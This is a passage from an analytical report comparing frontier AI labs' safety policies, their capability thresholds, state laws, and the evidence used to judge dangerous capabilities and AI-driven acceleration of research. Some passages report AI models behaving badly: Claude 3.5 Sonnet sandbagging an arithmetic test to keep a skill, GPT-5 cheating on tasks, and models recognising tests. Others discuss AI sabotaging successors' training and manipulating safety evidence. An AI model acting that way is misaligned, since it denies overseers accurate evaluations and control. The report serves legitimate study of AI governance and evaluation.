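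Anterola and colleagues rightly call these numbers illustrative. They themselves chose the values for extra attacks and for the effect of restricting access, and they compare a year's total harm with a legal limit that applies to a single incident. Their firmest conclusion is that the harm from open public access to such a model would exceed $1 billion even at the low end of the cybercrime estimates. Whether a vetting scheme would bring the harm below that level depends on how often it admits the wrong people, which only an audit could establish.

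When Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biology, they decided that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical minimum. Righetti had much the same evidence and published a number with a very wide range. His approach is more useful to a company that has to decide this month, because its decision will imply some value of p even if it refuses to estimate one. Anterola and colleagues' caution makes more sense for a regulator writing a limit that it must defend in court.

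The other two dangers in the frameworks, loss of control and the automation of AI research, have no comparable estimates. Ziosi and colleagues point to the lack of historical data on loss of control. Anterola and colleagues abandoned expected harm as a measure for the automation of AI research, since faster progress could worsen many dangers at once, and proposed watching for a jump in the rate of progress instead. A company can still work out C for a safeguard against either danger, and it can argue about L, but it has little basis for estimating p except the judgement of its own staff.

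## What triggers do the labs' current policies name?

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google name abilities and attach a response to each one. None of the three companies publishes a probability of catastrophe above which it would adopt a safeguard. The abilities are fairly similar across companies, but the responses differ. If a model could help specialists create a new kind of biological weapon, the policies call for OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards, for Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, and for Google to secure the weights and reduce the risk to an "acceptable" level before release.

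### Anthropic's plan and its advice to everyone else

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists its own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and a recommendation for the whole industry, which is usually more demanding. It calls the recommendations its "north star" but will not commit to meeting them alone, because it thinks the world could end up less safe if one company stopped while others carried on.

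A model meets Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now, including classifiers, vetting of users who get exemptions, and bounties for finding jailbreaks. It recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard, but doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

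For novel weapons, the threshold is a model that can replace scarce experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. With a model past the threshold, the team could do this without recruiting such a specialist.

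If it crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of requests, and to advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to the most worrying routes to a weapon. But it recommends that developers be able to resist even well-funded and well-staffed attackers, which would probably require security close to RAND's Level 4, the second-highest on its scale. ASL-3 does not cover the most sophisticated state attackers. Anthropic could therefore carry out its whole plan and still fall short of what it believes would keep the risk reliably low. It writes that it expects to meet its own recommendation for known weapons, but makes no such statement about novel ones.

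The threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings applies when an organisation relies heavily on AI systems, gives them extensive access to sensitive assets, and the systems can act alone and covertly well enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this will first arise inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A developer could cross the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access. Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the sabotage will not happen, supported by measures such as code review, restrictions on internal use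 and evidence that the models do not deceive people.

The last threshold covers systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could upset international security. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. Its plan for this threshold, the longest of the four, is to fund unconventional security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment systematically, and build an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than its bounty hunters. Under the far more ambitious recommendation, no user, even one backed by a leading state, and no insider, including the chief executive, should become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation is also that developers allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence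 about their own safety, because the systems may by then be producing much of it.

None of the four plans includes an instruction to stop. Anthropic promises to delay development only in an appendix about its position relative to competitors, although it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Its main obligation is to publish risk assessments. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the absolute risk left after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but staff can use the model in the meantime.

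The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and any plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision themselves only when it rests largely on marginal risk. Outside review is required if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

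### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks fewer dangers but has firmer rules for them. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April, covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, not possible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories of ability meet these criteria. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat.

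| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
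| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

A High model needs tighter security while OpenAI is still developing it, but most of its other safeguards can wait until release. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must have protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use the model. Cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, because a model that can break into computers might get past the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it. For self-improvement, the specific guidelines for a High model list only security, so OpenAI could give every researcher a capable AI engineer without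 triggering any further safeguard in that category.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. When OpenAI wrote the framework, it had not decided what those safeguards should be, so the rule in all three categories was to "halt further development" until it had. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. It said the safeguards had to prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with the model, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took without authorisation. OpenAI released Astra two days later. The blog post in effect set OpenAI's Critical standard for cybersecurity, while the 2025 instruction to halt still applies to biology and self-improvement.

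OpenAI has also begun to apply safeguards at points that the framework barely covers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would apply whenever a large run is about to proceed, even if no test had shown a dangerous ability. OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practice, and had already promised in August that the Preparedness Framework would expand to cover training as well as deployment.

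The framework gives the final decision to OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board's safety committee can review the decision and the full board can reverse it, but the framework does not require either to approve it beforehand.

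### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets each level by tracing the main foreseeable paths to such harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need. The framework has levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, by contrast, judged that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and deals with it under other policies.

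Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for abilities that pose a significant risk but fall short of critical. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning how well a model can act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still used the scheme in October, assessing that model's CBRN abilities against both tracked and critical levels.

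Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to warn staff before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and draw up a response, which normally means adding safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may respond by moving the alert threshold.

When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google requires filters, monitoring and similar protections only for external deployment. Its employees can keep training the model and using it internally without them, as long as the weights are adequately secured. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes the security standard for misuse risks as "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google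 can also accept a lower security level, for example if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

At a critical level for machine-learning research, Google also requires the protections before "high-risk" internal deployment, though still not before further training. Not requiring them for internal use makes sense for biological weapons, since a model that can help make one does little harm inside Google unless somebody steals it or an employee misuses it. It is harder to defend for cyberattack, because a model with that ability could do damage from inside the company. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards for internal use at that point for this reason. Google treats cyberattack as a misuse risk, so its rules require protections for internal use only if the model also reaches one of the research or misalignment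 levels.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve developers with a published policy. As of 2025, the policies of four other large companies varied widely in form.

Meta based its triggers on catastrophic outcomes. If a model would uniquely enable one of them and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development. If a model would help significantly but not make the outcome possible by itself, Meta would keep it in-house until safeguards had lowered the risk. Microsoft rated models from low to critical and committed to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Amazon set critical thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and would not release a model that crossed one without appropriate safeguards.

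xAI chose a number. It would release a system only if the system answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden requests. An outsider can check that rule far more easily than anything in the other policies, but it measures how often a model refuses and not how much harm an answer could do. It is also fairly lax. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times against a system at the limit would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

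### The three main policies compared

| Trigger | Required response | Does it cover training and internal deployment? | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Mainly through security around the weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers | Mainly through security around the weights | Same |
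| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk | Yes; internal use is the main concern | Same |
| Anthropic: automated research | Security projects, full logging, alignment assessments, external review of reports | Yes, both | Same |
| OpenAI: High | Safeguards before release | Security during development; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use in cybersecurity only | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
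| OpenAI: Critical | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist | Yes, both | Same |
| Google: misuse levels | Reduce risk to an acceptable level before external release; adequate security | Security only | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Google: research and misalignment levels | Same, and also before high-risk internal deployment | High-risk internal use; training through security only | Same |

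OpenAI's Critical level is the only entry that requires staff to stop building a model. In every other row, the company can continue if it judges its protections or its explanation good enough.

### The same weapon under two policies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies on biological and chemical weapons look almost identical, but they could classify the same model differently. Suppose a model could guide a science graduate through making a known toxin, in amounts that might kill a few people. It would probably count as High under OpenAI's policy, because that level covers meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. It might not reach Anthropic's threshold, which requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage and that the model help people use it as well as make or obtain it.

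The two companies also measure a model's help to attackers differently. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so it doesn't count as less dangerous just because other AI systems are now as capable. Anthropic uses a fixed comparison like this for novel weapons but not for known ones. For known weapons, someone could therefore argue that a new model does not "significantly" help an attacker who already has other good models.

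Suppose a model connected to laboratory equipment could produce a regulated pathogen, one that scientists have known for decades, from start to finish without a person. The model would meet one of OpenAI's conditions for Critical. Anthropic's policy would treat the pathogen as a non-novel weapon and have the company maintain the protections it already has. If each company followed its policy to the letter, OpenAI would halt development, while Anthropic might have nothing new to do.

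For novel weapons, the policies differ partly in who the model is helping. OpenAI considers an expert who uses a model to develop an agent comparable to those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most dangerous. Anthropic considers a funded team that lacks a top specialist, and its benchmark is a pandemic like COVID-19. A new agent could be deadly enough for OpenAI's Critical level without being able to spread as far as COVID-19 did. OpenAI's wording is stricter in all three cases. But a Critical finding is so disruptive that OpenAI has more reason to conclude that a borderline model falls just short.

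### Words that leave room for judgement

Much in these policies depends on a few adverbs and adjectives. Anthropic's thresholds depend on whether a model can "significantly" help an attacker and whether an argument for safety is "strong". OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Google requires an "acceptable" level of risk and safeguards "proportionate" to that risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

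Anthropic's word "significantly" could cover a wide range of risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. If a model raised it to 0.4%, one reader might call the change insignificant because the estimate is so uncertain, while another might call it significant because the risk had grown by a third. If each life is valued at $8.75 million, the extra tenth of a percentage point amounts to about $875 million in expected losses a year, enough to justify almost any filter.

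OpenAI's phrase is odder, because minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, while reducing it sufficiently only means making it small enough. The framework gives no figure for either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The framework lists ways to test a safeguard, such as measuring how much effort expert attackers need to defeat it. It also tells staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard they choose, but they do this case by case, and the chief executive can accept whatever risk remains.

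Companies have a reasonable defence for not specifying every test and control in advance. Anthropic found that lists of specific controls for future models were too rigid, and writes that it cannot yet give detailed advance notice of which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It admits the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. To address this, it would prefer third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

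That defence is convincing for the choice of tests and safeguards, since both change quickly, but much weaker for the amount of risk a company will tolerate. Anthropic could leave its methods unspecified and still write down whether "significantly more likely" means a 10% increase or a doubling. Until it does, its chief executive and an employee interpret the phrase, and both work for the company that would pay for the safeguard.

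Discretion can also lead to more caution. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, that it has treated models as past a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had crossed it but could not rule it out. A fixed cutoff score on a test might not have allowed that.

### What the laws require

Lawmakers have mostly required companies to define thresholds but let them decide where to set them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they decide on safeguards. The law covers extensive internal use as well as release. It sets the size of the harm at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't set a probability or capability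 level at which a developer must act. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish a framework and let them choose its thresholds.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about the form triggers must take. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and justify the level of risk they accept. Each company decides where its tiers lie, but it must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria.

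OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the EU. It has three tiers each for cyberattack, CBRN weapons and loss of control, though OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It has no tiers yet for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may handle better. The framework counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Although the dollar figures differ by a factor of more than a hundred, the top two CBRN tiers match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels almost word for word. The size of the harm therefore probably had little to do with where OpenAI set these thresholds.

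SB 53 makes a company's own promises more binding, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its published framework. It therefore matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but it has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The rule to halt development at the Critical level appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could probably break it without violating the document that California requires it to follow. Anthropic similarly deals with SB 53's definitions in a compliance framework outside its RSP.

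## What evidence would show that a model has dangerous capabilities?

Most thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help, such as making a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. Developers can't test this directly, so evaluators run easier tests and infer from the results whether the model has crossed a threshold. That inference can fail at several points, and the results are often unclear, so a company also needs a rule for what to do when it can't tell.

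### From a test score to a decision

The cheapest evidence comes from automated benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks that a program can mark. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. A lab can run a test like this on every new version of a model. But the score only measures how well the model answers questions, and a person who gets a correct answer still has to apply it in the laboratory.

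Expert red-teaming gives slightly more direct evidence of danger. Specialists question the model at length, often with its refusals removed, and judge whether its advice would work. A biologist may notice that a plausible protocol omits an important step, an error that an automated grader could miss. The findings depend on who the experts are and how hard they try. Drawing out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, takes skill and computing power, and a half-hearted attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

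Trials that compare people with and without the model come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe, and researchers call the difference between the groups uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. One group could use the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or about four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial didn't show that AI helps novices, but it also didn't rule out that AI more than doubles their chances of success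 on a typical task. By the time the results came out, the companies had moved on to newer models.

Finally, evaluators must assume how much money, time and training real attackers would have, and what they could do without the model. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the company's 2024 policy, quotes one set of assumptions, in which attackers have funding and up to a year but start with no expertise. What they could do with the model is compared with what they could have done using the online resources of 2023. If evaluators assumed the attackers were more skilled at the start, the same model would look less dangerous because it would have less to add.

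Records of actual misuse can correct some of these guesses. Anthropic (2026) studied cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people abused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and tried to work out how much AI had added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Such cases are good evidence about what criminals already do, but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes such as epidemics, because a developer has to judge whether its models could contribute to one before it happens.

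### Two burdens of proof

A company can add safeguards once the evidence shows that a model is dangerous, or unless the evidence rules the danger out. These rules lead to different decisions only when the evidence does neither.

Suppose a developer tests 100 models over the years, of which 20 really are dangerous, and gets the following results. The numbers are invented.

| Test result | Dangerous models | Safe models |
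|---|---|---|
| Clear sign of danger | 8 | 2 |
| Unclear | 11 | 38 |
| Danger ruled out | 1 | 40 |

If the developer waits for a clear sign of danger, it applies the safeguard to eight dangerous models and two safe ones, and releases 12 dangerous models without it. If it requires evidence that rules out danger, it misses only one dangerous model but applies the safeguard to 40 safe ones. The stricter rule therefore applies the safeguard to 49 more models, 11 of them dangerous. That is worth it if the safeguard prevents harm worth more than about 4.5 times its cost on each dangerous model (49 divided by 11). A filter for known biological weapons probably meets that condition easily, but keeping a model off the market for a year might not.

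The choice of rule also affects how much a company gains from testing well. A company that adds safeguards only when tests prove danger can avoid them by testing badly, because weak tests rarely prove danger. Under the stricter rule, which requires safeguards unless tests rule out danger, the company needs good tests to avoid them. This is a strong reason to prefer the stricter rule when the company runs its own tests, even if it leads to some unnecessary precautions.

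Anthropic's earlier policy included a version of the stricter rule. Anthropic could release a model under its basic protections, ASL-2, only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the model needed ASL-3 protections.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had applied those protections. For every earlier model, the company had clearly ruled out that the model crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It said it could no longer do this for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model crossed the threshold.

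A small trial contributed to that decision. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored an average of 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, each give or take 13 points. The second average was 2.53 times the first. Anthropic had roughly estimated beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of five or more would add significant risk.

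Opus 4's measured ratio was below the danger threshold, but if both averages were off by the full stated margins, the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. The trial was too small to distinguish an acceptable model from a dangerous one, so under a rule that required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its old protections. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42%, a ratio of about 1.7, and Anthropic kept that model at ASL-2.

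OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already reported in February that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices that kind of help, and it had warned in June that it expected coming models to reach High. Ruling out dangerous capabilities is also harder for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can look up papers and use software to make up for information the underlying model lacks.

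The laboratory trial with novices, which ran that same summer, found no significant benefit from AI but did not rule out a large one. The main protection in both cases was a set of filters, and the share of computing that Anthropic's filters use has since fallen to around 1%. On that evidence, both companies' decisions were reasonable, even if neither model would ever have helped anyone build a weapon. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

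Anthropic has been less strict about novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model they share could help with known weapons but could not replace the rare experts needed to create new ones. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. A company that insisted on ruling out the danger might have treated the model as past the threshold. Anthropic's decision probably made little difference for Fable 5.1, the public version, because its biology filters already went well beyond known weapons. It matters more for Mythos 5.1, which vetted users can run with looser filters.

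### Why tests stop being informative

If tests get worse while models get better, more results will be inconclusive. A company that requires safeguards unless tests rule out danger would then have to apply them to nearly every model, while a company that waits for proof of danger would apply them to almost none. Three problems are making models harder to test.

One problem is saturation: once a model gets nearly every question right, a better model can't score much higher. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that this had happened to its best task-based tests of automated research. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still rated that danger "low", but with noticeably less conviction. METR's evaluators have the same trouble with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model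 capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but it can't rule out the next, more advanced one. Developers can write harder tests, though tasks that would take a skilled team several weeks are expensive to build and mark, and models may soon saturate those too.

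A lab can also survey the staff who use the model every day, as Anthropic did for its February 2026 Risk Report. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's research had also shown that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

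METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, was very low. METR relied on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but that is not very reassuring, because its method would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

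Another problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, versus 92% for people. Anthropic concedes in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

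A test can still measure a model's abilities when the model knows it is being tested, just as an exam measures what students know. The result becomes unreliable if the model has a reason to do badly. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an experiment that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet such a reason. The model took an arithmetic test along with documentation stating that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove the skill. It scored 34%, compared with 99% when the documentation encouraged high scores. The setup was artificial and doesn't show that models do the same in real safety tests, but it does show that a model can underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging.

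METR tried to check for strategic underperformance when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI system read through GPT-5's written reasoning and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about how it had built the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The same review found that the model cheated on many tasks, which raises scores, so the raw results could have misled evaluators in either direction. The method depends on honest answers from the company and on reasoning that a reader can follow, and it would fail if the model hid its intentions in that reasoning. Determining whether models have such intentions requires evidence about their behavior as well as their abilities.

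### The automated-research threshold

These problems all affect the threshold that companies are now closest to disputing in public. Anthropic's policy sets two ways for its models to cross the line for automated AI research. One is that they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning no more than five times the cost of the people. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

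- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the normal rate.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
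- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. Because AI progress compounds, this is a much larger jump than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. At double the rate, one year would bring the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

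If AI speeds up only the software, computing power still grows 3-fold, and the remaining 27-fold improvement has to come from better algorithms. That is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year (3 × 3 × 3).

This is very different from doubling the productivity of researchers, though the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic clarified which it meant in version 3.1 of the policy, in April 2026, after readers pointed out that an earlier wording allowed either meaning. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on METR's investigation of Anthropic, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work.

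Cotra assumes that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery in a common economic model is proportional to the square root of labor multiplied by the square root of computing power. With no extra computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labor, because a lab that uses up the easy ideas faster soon has to work harder for each new one.

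### METR's estimate

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff used Anthropic's internal data to measure how much progress had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

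If METR measured the same kind of progress as in Anthropic's example, a year of 9-fold progress would have become a year of 81-fold progress, with a range from 17-fold to 729-fold. The speed-up could therefore be modest and well short of the threshold, or far past it.

The main public evidence is AECI, an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Changing the assumptions or the set of models affects the result considerably.

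| Measure of Anthropic's pace since October 2025 | Compared with its earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be unsurprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the second row understates the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The METR team was also not unanimous.

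METR's baseline also differs from Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much, but METR used the average for March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been an unusually slow period for the company. If Anthropic's best earlier pace had been 20% above that average, METR's factor of 2 would shrink to about 1.7 under the policy. Cotra concluded from the same report that the company had already crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

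The threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times faster at their own work with the best internal model, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its trial with programmers supports that caution.

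Much of the case rests on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The scores of unreleased models also make it much harder to defend explaining the index data as a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could explain the data that way.

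### What Anthropic knew in the summer

METR also looked back at the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, the cutoff for its August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but had not yet reached a doubling. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

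METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is fair, since no measurement in this field is accurate to 0.03. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the early-warning line. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

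Under Anthropic's policy, this threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so a company that considers one plausible but doesn't expect it can report that the threshold has not been crossed. A company that had to rule out a doubling would have treated the threshold as crossed in August.

### The determination of 10 November

Anthropic changed its position across three versions of the documents for its sale of shares, which Zinner (2026) compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of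 progress. It also removed its statement that it had not designated any current model as past the threshold.

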